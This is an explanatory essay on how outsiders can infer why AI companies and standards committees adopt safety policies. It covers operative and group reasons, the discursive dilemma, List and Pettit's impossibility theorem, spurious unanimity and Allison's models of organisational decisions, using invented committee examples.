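# Inferring why AI labs and standards committees adopt their safety policies

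## What it means to ask why a group adopted a safety policy

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) adopt policies to limit the harm their systems might do. Standards bodies, which write technical rules for whole industries, do the same for AI products in general. Both usually publish a reason with the policy, but the people who agreed to it may have had other reasons, which they may not have shared with one another. Philosophers, researchers on organisations and courts have all had to infer from the outside why a group did something, mostly for decisions unrelated to AI.

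An invented case helps separate the things people mean by "the reason". An AI company has finished training a model, and three executives decide by majority vote whether to release it. All three vote to withhold it. The general counsel fears that publishers will sue over the text in the training data. The head of product thinks that releasing the model would let rivals study it and catch up. The head of safety worries that criminals would use it to break into computer networks. None of them wants to argue about the others' reasons, so they agree to write in the minutes only that outside testers have not finished their work. A week later the company announces that it is withholding the model because of the danger of misuse. Nobody at the company has yet noticed that the model sometimes repeats private medical details from its training data.

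### Five answers to one question

Each executive had an *operative reason*, a consideration that actually moved that person to support the policy. Philosophers call this a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines it as a reason for which someone acts, and uses Othello to show that it can be false. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, although she has been faithful. Similarly, the head of product's vote rests on his belief that rivals would learn something from the model, even if that belief is wrong.

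A person can also hold a reason without acting on it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but who acts on only one of these reasons. The general counsel may sincerely believe that criminals would misuse the model, and might say so under oath, but she voted as she did because of the lawsuit. Her honest agreement with the announced reason is therefore weak evidence that it explains her vote.

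A *justification* is an argument that the policy is right, whether or not it moved anyone to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Chancellor (the British finance minister) who taxes sugary drinks, which will reduce child obesity. That benefit would count just as much in favour of the tax if a corrupt Chancellor introduced it because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. In the invented case, the leak of medical details is a strong justification that no executive knows about. Most philosophers treat such reasons as facts, which can count for or against an act before anyone notices them. Others, the "perspectivists", hold that a fact bears on what people ought to do only if they know it or could reasonably believe it, so for them the leak starts to justify the policy when someone finds it. On either view, proof that the head of product wanted to protect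 a lead would not show that the company should have released the model.

Inferring a group's reason from its members' reasons requires an argument. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* had a government in the Chancellor's place. Some of its members own shares in a low-sugar drinks firm, and the entry concludes that the government's reason for the tax is then not, or not solely, the good one. To support that conclusion, we would need to know how many members must be shareholders and whether they must hold the deciding votes.

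From here on, a *group reason* is a consideration that the group accepted through its own decision procedure. The invented company's group reason is the unfinished testing, because the committee recorded only that reason in its minutes. None of the three executives based their vote on it. If they had voted without recording a reason, the company would have had a policy but no group reason for it.

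Philosophers disagree about whether acceptance is enough. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, allows that a group can believe something for a reason that none of its members shares. Her example is a company that believes it is not polluting the local river. Every decision-maker believes this because of the evidence, while the company believes it because of the bottom line. The difference may show if the evidence pointed to pollution and a clean-up would be expensive, since the individuals would then change their minds and the company would not. But Brown sketches a causal account, and she denies that a group establishes its reason by announcing "we believe this because of that". On her account, the minuted sentence would be the company's reason only if it had helped cause the decision, which it did not. Brown (2021), in *Group motivation*, finds problems in both of the main kinds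 of account of what it is for a group to act on a reason, so the question remains open. An advantage of defining a group's reason by procedure is that an outsider can check it against a document. This definition covers the reason the group formally accepted, and a different term is needed for what caused the decision.

A *necessary reason* is a consideration without which the group would not have adopted the policy. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, applies a test of this kind to Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods. If the price had been too high, Amazon would have had no reason to buy and would not have bought, so the purchase was sensitive to that reason. At the invented company, the general counsel would have voted for release if she had not feared a lawsuit, but her two colleagues would still have formed a majority against it. The same holds for the other two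 reasons, so the decision had three operative reasons but no necessary one.

Small changes to the story would change which reasons were necessary. If the committee could withhold a model only by unanimous vote, all three reasons would be necessary. Under majority rule, the danger of misuse would have been necessary if the general counsel had feared a suit from the victims of break-ins instead of one from publishers, because neither she nor the head of safety would then have voted to withhold a model that nobody could misuse. So whether a reason was necessary depends on the voting rule and on how the members' reasons are related, and an outsider cannot learn either from a published text. The test is also fallible. Brown treats such "what if" questions as evidence that further facts can overturn, since a person who loses one ground for a belief may find another. Without the worry about publishers,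 the general counsel might have thought of a different legal risk and voted the same way.

The fifth answer is the *stated rationale*, the reason the group publishes for its policy. In this case it is misuse. One of the three executives did vote on that ground, so the announcement was not a lie. But the committee had not agreed on misuse as its reason, and the company would have withheld the model even without it.

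### Who decides, and what they adopt

Operative reasons belong to people, so an observer has to know whose reasons to look for. Silver adopts the term "operative members" for those in a group who have the relevant authority to decide. In an AI company these are usually a handful of executives, with a board of directors above them and a safety committee that advises or reviews. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy itself, and the board approved them in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Even a company's policy may therefore pass through two or three groups, and each can support it for its own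 reasons.

Standards bodies spread the decision more widely. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts nominated by national standards bodies draft the text in working groups, acting in a personal capacity. The committee then looks for consensus, which in ISO's usage does not mean unanimity, before the national bodies vote, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. A national body typically settles its position in a committee at home, which may include companies, officials, academics and consumer groups. Each country's vote is therefore itself the product of a group decision, and the same five questions apply to it.

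The main kind of company policy at issue is the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy for assessing and handling severe risks from its most capable models. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The frameworks vary in name ("Frontier AI Framework", "Safety and Security Framework") and in level of detail. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on AI systems that act autonomously. They commonly describe how the developer will test a model, what level of dangerous capability will trigger extra protection, how the model will be secured against theft, and how the developer might respond to a bad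 test result, from restricting access to pausing development.

Real decisions of this kind can look much like the invented one. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models, and each said it did so because its own tests could not rule out that the models could help someone make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many of the frameworks do not explicitly link a capability to the harm it could do, and that readers often have to guess a developer's risk tolerance from the response it chooses. Even with a stated rationale, a reader may therefore learn what the company will do at a threshold but not why it set the threshold there.

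### From members' reasons to an outsider's inference

Members of a group have reasons for supporting a policy, the group turns their support into a decision, and somebody writes a public explanation. An observer tries to infer the members' reasons from that explanation and whatever else has become public.

Some information is missing from the start because people misjudge their own reasons. More is lost at the vote, which records whether each member supported the policy but not why. In the invented company's tally, the three votes look identical, and there is no record of whether the general counsel agonised for a week while the head of safety never hesitated.

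The group then has to give its explanation in one voice. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), an organised group needs either an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice" to be able to make and honour commitments. A constructed voice need not match what any member thinks. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes an unusually open disclaimer about this. Over 100 experts guided the work and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content, but according to the disclaimer, the text "does not necessarily represent the views of" its chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The invented company attached no such notice to its announcement, so a reader would naturally take the misuse argument for the shared view of the people in charge.

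The last step is difficult for a different reason: many histories lead to the same text. The company would have published the same announcement if all three executives had feared misuse. It might also have published it if none of them had, and the press office had picked the reason likely to be best received. To tell these histories apart, the observer needs evidence that would probably have looked different under each, such as an internal email, a later edit to the policy, or a step that cost the company money.

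### Why the answer matters

Studying a policy's justification is enough to judge whether the policy is good. The other senses of "reason" matter for predicting what the group will do next. *Corporate Moral Motivation* (MacDonald, 2019) observes that evaluating and predicting a company's behaviour seems to require some understanding of what motivates it, and that scepticism that companies have motives at all and cynicism about what those motives are both get in the way.

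Suppose that six months after the announcement, the invented company builds a filter that reliably stops the break-ins. An outsider who believed the stated rationale would expect a release. But only the head of safety changes her vote, so the company still withholds the model. Suppose instead that a court throws out the publishers' claims and a rival launches an equally good model. The general counsel and the head of product switch to release, and the company ships the model even though it is as easy to misuse as it was at the announcement. The outsider would call this a broken promise. Someone who knew the three operative reasons and the voting rule could have predicted both outcomes.

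Brown makes a related point with the example of a museum. Of its 100 guards, 60 believe that a colleague is planning a theft, but 20 of them suspect Albert, 20 suspect Bernard and 20 suspect Cecil. It then turns out that Albert was only planning a surprise party. This undermines the group's belief if it rests on Albert's guilt, but not if it rests on Bernard's or Cecil's. The news also removes the majority, because only 40 believers remain once Albert's 20 accusers drop out. The executives' decision could survive the loss of any one reason because it had a vote to spare. A policy that only just passed may not survive if one bloc's reason turns out to be wrong, even if the published reason is unaffected.

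A group's motive for adopting a policy matters more when nobody outside can enforce the policy. If a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, the company's original motive for accepting the rule matters less when forecasting what it will do. Many of the measures in frontier safety frameworks are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its own in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need to steal to copy a model.

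A group's reasons for keeping a policy can also come to differ from its reasons for adopting it. Executives leave, and their successors may keep a rule because customers have come to rely on it, even though nobody had that reason when the company adopted it.

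## How members with different reasons can adopt one policy

Three executives at the invented company voted the same way, each for a different reason. They voted only on whether to withhold the model, so their disagreement about the reasons never came up. A committee can reveal such disagreement by voting on the reasons as well, but the views it adopts may then contradict one another.

### Majorities for both premises and against the conclusion

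Suppose that a company's policy is to release a model if its tests are valid and its safeguards are adequate, and otherwise to withhold it. Three committee members, Ruth, Samir and Tess, read the same file and reach these judgments:

| | Tests valid? | Safeguards adequate? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samir | Yes | No | No |
| Tess | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

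All three members apply the policy correctly. Samir thinks the safeguards are too weak and Tess distrusts the tests, so both vote against the release. Yet the committee votes two to one that the tests are valid, two to one that the safeguards are adequate, and two to one against the release that follows from those findings. This is a *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes on the premises contradict the majority vote on the conclusion. It arises because a different pair of members makes up each majority, and only Ruth belongs to both pairs that accept a premise.

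The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the pattern in courts with several judges. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) illustrates it with *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case about a confession. Of the three justices whose votes Porello presents, two accepted that the confession was coerced and two accepted that it had affected the trial's outcome, but only one voted for the retrial that the two findings together required.

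Ruth's committee could avoid the contradiction by voting on either the premises or the conclusion, but not both. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote on each premise, and the results commit the company to releasing the model. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they reason privately and vote only on release, so the company withholds the model. The same three people with the same opinions reach opposite policies depending on the procedure. Valuing deliberation doesn't settle which procedure to use because, as Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the ideal of deliberative democracy is ambiguous between the two.

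The choice also affects what the company can truthfully say afterwards. If it released the model after voting on the premises, it could announce that the committee had found the tests valid and the safeguards adequate, although only Ruth believes both. If it withheld the model after a conclusion-based vote, it would have less to report, because this procedure leaves the group's judgment on the premises unspecified (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*). The company could not say that the committee found the tests invalid, since Ruth and Samir think they were valid, or that it found the safeguards inadequate, since Ruth and Tess think they were adequate. The most specific statement with majority support is that at least one of the two conditions was not met. A committee may therefore give a vague rationale because its members agree on nothing more precise,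 not only because it has something to hide.

The committee could also make its minutes consistent by keeping its decision to withhold the model and reversing its finding on a premise, recording that the safeguards were inadequate. An outsider who read the minutes would then think the committee withheld the model because the safeguards were inadequate, when in fact it had derived that finding from the decision.

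Each member of a committee of three can hold any of four combinations of views on the two premises, so 64 committees are possible. Only six of them produce the dilemma, one for each way of assigning the three sets of views in the table to the three members. If all combinations were equally likely, the dilemma would occur in about 9% of three-member committees, and the share would rise towards a quarter in very large ones. But real members influence one another, so the true rate could be far from either figure.

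A group can reach a unanimous decision even when no specific reason for it has majority support. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase, although two of the three accept each condition.

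### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Replacing majority voting with another rule may not solve this problem, because List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules fails in the same way. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgments into a set of judgments for the group. The group must judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that joint claim.

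List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if, for every claim on the list, the member accepts either the claim or its negation. They are consistent if the member never accepts both, and deductively closed if the member also accepts any claim on the list that follows from the others they accept. List and Pettit then ask whether a procedure can give the group judgments with the same properties while meeting three conditions.

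*Universal domain* requires the procedure to work for every possible combination of such individual views, including combinations like the one on Ruth's committee.

*Anonymity* requires that the committee's judgments not depend on who holds which opinions. If Samir and Tess exchanged opinions, the judgments would have to stay the same.

*Systematicity* requires that the group's judgment on a claim depend only on the members' judgments on that claim, and that the same pattern of support produce the same verdict for every claim. If two members' votes are enough to establish that the tests are valid, the same two members' votes must be enough to establish that the model should stay unreleased. List and Pettit concede that this condition is more controversial than the others.

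The theorem is that no procedure meets all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. The table above nearly proves this for a committee of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many members support it. Three claims have exactly two supporters each, namely that the tests are valid, that the safeguards are adequate, and that these are not both true. The procedure must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the committee contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces the committee to accept their negations, which also contradict one another, because the tests would be invalid and the safeguards inadequate, yet the tests would also be valid and the safeguards adequate. Requiring one vote or all three votes instead of a majority does not help.

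Real committees do reach consistent positions, so they must be giving up at least one condition of List and Pettit's impossibility result. One option List and Pettit discuss is giving up universal domain, which members can do by talking until their views converge. Their views need to converge only enough that the members, if odd in number, could stand in a line where, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent because that person's judgments are.

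A group gives up anonymity when it lets a particular person settle the matter. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this authority. A group that uses the premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it votes on some claims and derives the rest from the results.

A committee can also avoid contradictions by taking no position on divisive questions, though its views will then be incomplete. With three claims to settle, it could accept only those that more than two thirds of its members support. If all three claims had that much support, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would accept all three. Because that member's views are consistent, the three claims must be consistent too. But on Ruth's committee no claim would reach the threshold, so the committee would have no view on the tests, the safeguards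 or the release.

To interpret a committee's published reason, an outsider needs to know how the committee dealt with disagreement. If members really came to agree, most of them may share that reason. If a chief executive broke the deadlock, the reason may be that person's alone. If the committee reasoned from premises, there may be no member who accepts all of it.

### Five votes and 243 possible assignments of reasons

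Committees also face the reverse situation, in which everyone agrees on the conclusion and nobody asks about the reasons. Suppose that five members vote 5–0 to withhold a model, and that each has exactly one of three reasons: misuse, a possible lawsuit, or the advantage that rivals would gain. There are 3^5 = 243 ways to assign the reasons, all consistent with the same 5–0 vote. No reason has a majority in 90 of them (37%), and all five members share a reason in only three.

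The 37% is the share of possible assignments with no majority reason. It equals the probability of finding no majority reason only if members pick their reasons independently and each reason is equally likely. Colleagues read the same briefings and listen to the same persuasive people, which makes a shared reason more likely. If each member independently had a 60% chance of acting on misuse and a 20% chance of acting on each of the other reasons, the probability would fall to about 20%. The example also ignores members who act on several reasons.

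Suppose all five members of a committee support a policy, two because they fear misuse, two because they fear a lawsuit and one because she worries about rivals. If a member who loses her reason changes her vote, then under majority rule the policy still passes 3–2 when either the danger of misuse or the threat of a lawsuit disappears, and 4–1 when the worry about rivals does. No single reason is necessary, although the policy fails if any two disappear together. Under a unanimity rule, all three reasons would be necessary, as they would have been for the three executives.

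Applied to all 243 assignments, the same test gives these results:

| Members holding each reason | Assignments | Necessary reasons if 3 votes suffice | Necessary reasons if 4 votes are needed | Necessary reasons if all 5 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–1–0 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–2–0 | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3–1–1 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2–2–1 | 90 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Under majority rule, a reason is necessary only if at least three members hold it, so there is never more than one necessary reason. The middle column fits a two-thirds rule, since four is the smallest number of votes out of five that reaches two thirds. Under that rule, a reason held by only one member is never necessary, but a reason shared by any two members is.

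A 5–0 tally does not show which column applies, because a committee that needs only three votes can still get five. The observer has to look up the rule in a charter or written procedures, which bodies that work by consensus often publish. If a 2–2–1 committee names only misuse in its announcement, the announcement misleads differently under each rule. Under majority rule, the company would have withheld the model even without the misuse concern, like the invented company. Under unanimity, misuse was necessary, but so were the two reasons the announcement omits.

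### Unanimity that rests on opposed beliefs

The reasons in the five-member example were different but compatible, since misuse, a lawsuit and a rival's gain could all follow from one release. People who disagree about the facts and want opposite things can also agree on a policy.

Suppose two directors, A and B, both vote to publish a model's test results. A wants the results to reassure the public and is 90% sure they will. B wants them to alarm the public, perhaps because alarm would bring stricter laws, and is 90% sure they will. If each director assigns +1 to the outcome they want, −1 to the other outcome, and 0 to not publishing, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from publishing, so both strongly favour it.

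Averaging the two directors' beliefs gives a 50% chance of reassurance and a 50% chance of alarm. Averaging their values gives each outcome a score of 0, because one director's +1 cancels the other's −1. Publishing then has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing, so the averages give no reason to adopt the policy even though each director expects a large benefit from it.

This is *spurious unanimity*, unanimous support that rests on opposed beliefs and opposed values. The term comes from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. He applies it to any shared preference without shared reasons, but opposed beliefs and values are his central case. His example is a poor country that must decide whether to have a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect a flood of foreign goods and techniques to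 sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group values that way of life and supports the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra traffic and some convenience, leaving their way of life intact. Mongin argues that an international organisation ready to pay for the bridge should give this agreement no weight, because it could justify building only by appeal to the citizens' reasons, which contradict each other.

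*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, and either outcome is worth −2 when their values are averaged, because one man wins and the other dies. The duel they both chose now looks much worse than calling it off. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men agreed, not that somebody should stop it.

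They propose that society should follow a unanimous judgment only where everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that a society of rational agents meets this condition exactly when its values are a weighted combination of the members' values and its beliefs are a weighted combination of their beliefs. The averages used above are simple cases with equal weights.

Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they would agree for opposite reasons. But these choices can be constructed on paper, while a committee votes on only a handful of proposals. The proof does not show how often spurious unanimity would arise on those proposals.

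People can reach the same judgment for different reasons even when they hold the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example with two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think that the chance of a certain state of the world lies somewhere between 20% and 80%. In that state a reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other state the values are reversed. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Each declares one option at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in the range. Ann will not say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at 80% she expects 24 − 14 = 10 from the reform. Bob will not say so either, but his reason is that he expects 10 from it at 20%. The average value of the reform to the two of them is −20 in either state, so if they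 count equally, the status quo is better whatever the probability.

Safety committees often have to act on a wide range of risk estimates. If every member of a committee refuses to certify that the present rules are good enough, some may refuse because of the high end of the range and others because of the low end, even though they all accept the whole range. Receiving the same briefing, with the same range of estimates, does not show that they refused for the same reason.

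Averaging has its own weakness, which Mongin demonstrates with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each privately draw a ball and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume that the other person drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. Any average of their opinions would preserve their shared error. This kind of *spurious* agreement comes from scattered information and can arise without any conflict of values. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls it "complementary ignorance".

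The urn observer succeeds because he knows exactly how each person's answer depends on what they saw. Someone reading about a company's unanimous decision rarely knows this. The example also shows a limit on what the averages prove about A and B. If A's confidence came from a survey that B hadn't seen, it would make sense for them to exchange evidence before anyone averaged their views.

Opposed beliefs also make an agreement fragile. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) observe in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that incompatible beliefs, unlike different tastes, may mean that somebody is mistaken. Once the company publishes its results, the public's reaction will disappoint either A or B, and the disappointed director will then have a reason to oppose publishing the next set. In the five-member example, by contrast, the members could all turn out to be right, and having several independent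 grounds would strengthen the case for the policy.

### Why watching behaviour is not enough

A vote need not show what the voter prefers, though all these examples assume it does. Mongin describes a candidate who wins a presidential election unanimously, even though some electors prefer a rival and voted tactically, and others may even think the winner is the worst candidate. A committee member can likewise vote for a safety policy to keep a colleague's support on another matter.

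Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that observing an agent's behaviour, for however long, is not enough to determine what it wants. They represent an agent as a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, possibly badly. The observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation. Many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same policy. It could come from a perfectly rational agent who wants exactly what happens, a perfectly perverse agent who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst means, or an agent who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

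A committee member who always votes for strict safeguards may want them, may want lax ones but keep misjudging the effect of her votes, or may have no view and always follow the chair. More votes for strict safeguards would fit all three explanations. The problem is not only a lack of observations, because even an observer who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation could not determine the agent's motives from that behavior alone.

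Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not make the inference reliable. The artificial explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, since one can build them from the policy with a few extra instructions. The true account of a human being, with particular desires and biases, is likely to be more complicated, so a preference for simplicity can lead the observer to a wrong answer.

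Their theorem shows that ordinary judgments about motives depend on assumptions from outside the behaviour, for example that people usually pursue what they want with moderate competence. The judgments can still be useful. Such everyday assumptions quickly rule out the perverse voter, but they help less in choosing between two sensible motives, such as fear of misuse and fear of a lawsuit, when both would lead a competent person to vote the same way. The theorem also concerns only a single agent. An observer of a committee faces the same problem for each member, and then has to work out how the votes combined.

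### What narrows the possibilities

Before any evidence is considered, there are 243 possible ways to assign reasons to the five members who split 2–2–1. Different kinds of evidence reduce that number by different amounts.

The most direct evidence of members' reasons is a separate vote on them. If a secret ballot shows that two members cited misuse, two cited a lawsuit and one cited rivals, 30 assignments of reasons to members remain. The same reasons were necessary in all 30, because they differ only in who holds which reason. If the members sign opinions stating their reasons, as judges do when they agree on a result but not on its grounds, only one assignment remains. Even one reliable email revealing one member's reason cuts the 243 possible assignments to 81.

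But members may misreport their views on the reasons to get the outcome they want. Endriss and colleagues study this problem for the premise-based procedure, and it could arise on Ruth's committee. Samir believes that the tests are valid and the safeguards inadequate. If he answers honestly, both premises pass and the company releases a model that he thinks is unsafe. If he falsely says that the tests are invalid, that premise fails two to one and the company withholds the model. The minutes would then record a majority for a reason that only Tess believes. Endriss and colleagues proved that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether such a manoeuvre will succeed, but they warn against treating this as protection in practice. With only three members and two premises, anyone could work it out easily.

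Votes on reasons are weakened most as evidence of what members think when those votes control the decision, because members can then change the outcome by misstating their reasons. A false explanation given after a binding vote cannot change that outcome, though it may still protect a reputation or influence a later case. So it helps to know whether members gave their reasons before or after the decision became final.

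Repeated votes provide evidence of members' reasons even when nobody states them. Suppose that a court dismisses the publishers' claims, the committee votes again, and support for withholding falls from 5–0 to 3–2. If nothing else has changed, exactly two members were acting on the lawsuit, and 80 of the 243 assignments of reasons to members fit. If the committee publishes names with the votes, the observer knows which two they were, and only eight assignments remain, since each of the other three members was concerned about either misuse or rivals. Suppose that a new filter later removes the danger of misuse and two more named members switch. The one member still voting to withhold must be concerned about rivals, so only one assignment fits. If the committee had published only tallies, 30 assignments would still fit after both changes.

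The method works because each event removed only one reason, which real events rarely do. A court ruling may also change what rivals do, and a member who has lost one reason may find another, as Brown warned about "what if" tests in general. The method also helps only if the committee votes again, and a committee may never reopen a policy, even if every original reason for it has gone.

A and B vote the same way before publication, so no number of those votes would show that their reasons differ. Another vote could reveal the difference if publication alarms the public. A should then vote against publishing again, and B should vote for it more firmly. If they shared a reason, such as a belief that the public has a right to know, neither would have cause to switch.

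### Whether a group can have a reason of its own

Members' reasons may not explain a group's policy if the group can hold reasons independently of them. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that some groups can. When the worker-owners reason from their premises, the group concludes that it should give up the pay rise, although every worker rejects that conclusion. The group then acts on a judgment that none of its members holds, for reasons that it has accepted and can defend and apply again. Pettit concludes that such a group is an intentional subject, something that has beliefs and intentions in its own right.

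Pettit bases his case on what a group does over time, without supposing that there is a collective consciousness. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and these go on record. Sooner or later, those judgments bear on a new question. Pettit gives the example of a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more in other areas. If it will not borrow, its earlier promises rule this out, but a majority of its members may now vote for the extra spending, even if each of them has been consistent throughout. A party that followed every such vote would become a laughing-stock. To remain credible with members and outsiders, it must often let past judgments settle present ones, and so reason from premises as a group.

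On this account, a group can sincerely publish a reason that few or none of its members believe. Porello, following the philosopher Christian List, distinguishes three meanings of "the group believes this". A common attitude is one that every member shares. An aggregate attitude comes from a vote or a similar procedure. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. A company's announcement that "we believe the safeguards are adequate" could express any of the three. After a premise-based vote by Ruth's committee, the statement would accurately report an aggregate attitude, and perhaps a corporate one, but it would be false as a claim about what every member thinks.

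One objection is that few committees reason this way. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, remarks that outside courts with several judges, people seem to avoid complex collective reasoning and prefer to talk until they reach a consensus, "not necessarily by fair and democratic means". If the members of a safety committee talk until everyone can accept a policy and then vote once, they never vote on the premises, so the group has adopted no premises from which it could have reasoned.

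Pettit grants that members of social groups often agree on a course of action for different reasons, and that such groups cannot vote premise by premise because they have no agreed premises. But he replies that their decisions still accumulate. If a committee has adopted ten policies for ten unrelated sets of private reasons, those policies are on record and may already settle the eleventh question it considers.

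That reply gives a committee reasons for its later decisions, drawn from the earlier ones, but it doesn't give the committee a group reason for its first decision. If the five members withheld their first model without agreeing why, making consistent decisions later doesn't make misuse the reason they withheld it. The pressure to be consistent is also weaker for a group that can easily rewrite its record. Pettit accepts that a group may sometimes revoke an earlier judgment, or even tolerate a hidden inconsistency, but denies that it could do so routinely and stay credible. How much this constrains a company depends on whether outsiders track its commitments and whether it loses anything when they notice a change.

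Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who have their own doubts about the approach, describe Pettit as wanting to "personify" political communities and many other groups, so that the group as a whole must answer for its reasoning instead of its members individually. Someone trying to explain a safety policy can use the group's recorded premises to help predict what it will do while it feels bound by them, and the members' own reasons to help predict when they will vote to change those premises.

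When a recorded premise points to a result that most members dislike, a committee that actually reasons from its premises should either accept the result or openly reverse the premise and apply the reversal to later cases. If a committee cites premises only to support what a majority already wanted, an outsider has little reason to think it reasoned from them.

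## What counts as an organisation's motive

Asking for a company's motive assumes something about what a company is. People tend to look for a goal if they picture the company as a single mind, but for a procedure if they picture it as a set of departments. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) used three models to explain why the United States responded with a naval blockade when it discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Each model leads to a different kind of answer.

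### Three ways to explain a blockade

An analyst using the *rational-actor* model treats a nation as one person with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invading. The analyst would explain the choice of a blockade by its advantages. It was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack, it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and it used the American navy where it was strongest. The explanation is complete once the analyst finds a goal that the blockade served better than the alternatives did.

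This inference works backwards from what the nation did to what it must have wanted. The details of what it did can count against a proposed goal. Allison describes how two analysts, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, rejected the idea that the Soviets had placed missiles in Cuba merely to probe American intentions. They reasoned that a probe did not need the longer-range missiles the Soviets were also installing, which were more expensive and easier to spot.

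In the *routines* model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations that mostly do what they have practised. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Fidel Castro's government, proposed a much larger attack of as many as 500 sorties. Its planners had ruled out a small strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, after the blockade had begun, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days. The wrong label and the old war plan therefore partly explain the blockade, although neither was anybody's reason for choosing it.

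In the *bargaining* model, the leaders are rivals with unequal power, and each has a department, a reputation and a view of the national interest to defend. An analyst would ask who wanted the air strike, who wanted the blockade, and which alliance settled the matter. An analyst can often predict what people will argue from the jobs they hold. For example, when Congress argued over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called it a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it. The result may be a compromise that nobody would have chosen, so Allison warns that "action does not presuppose intention".

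People mean different things by "the reason", and each model leads to a different one. The bargaining model leads to the reasons particular people acted on. The routines model may lead only to a cause, not a reason. The rational-actor model leads to a single goal for the whole group, even if the group never adopted one. Official accounts tend to encourage people to assume a single goal. Allison points out that two well-known memoirs of the Kennedy White House presented the advisers as a united group of equals deliberating rationally, because the public thinks national security should be above politics.

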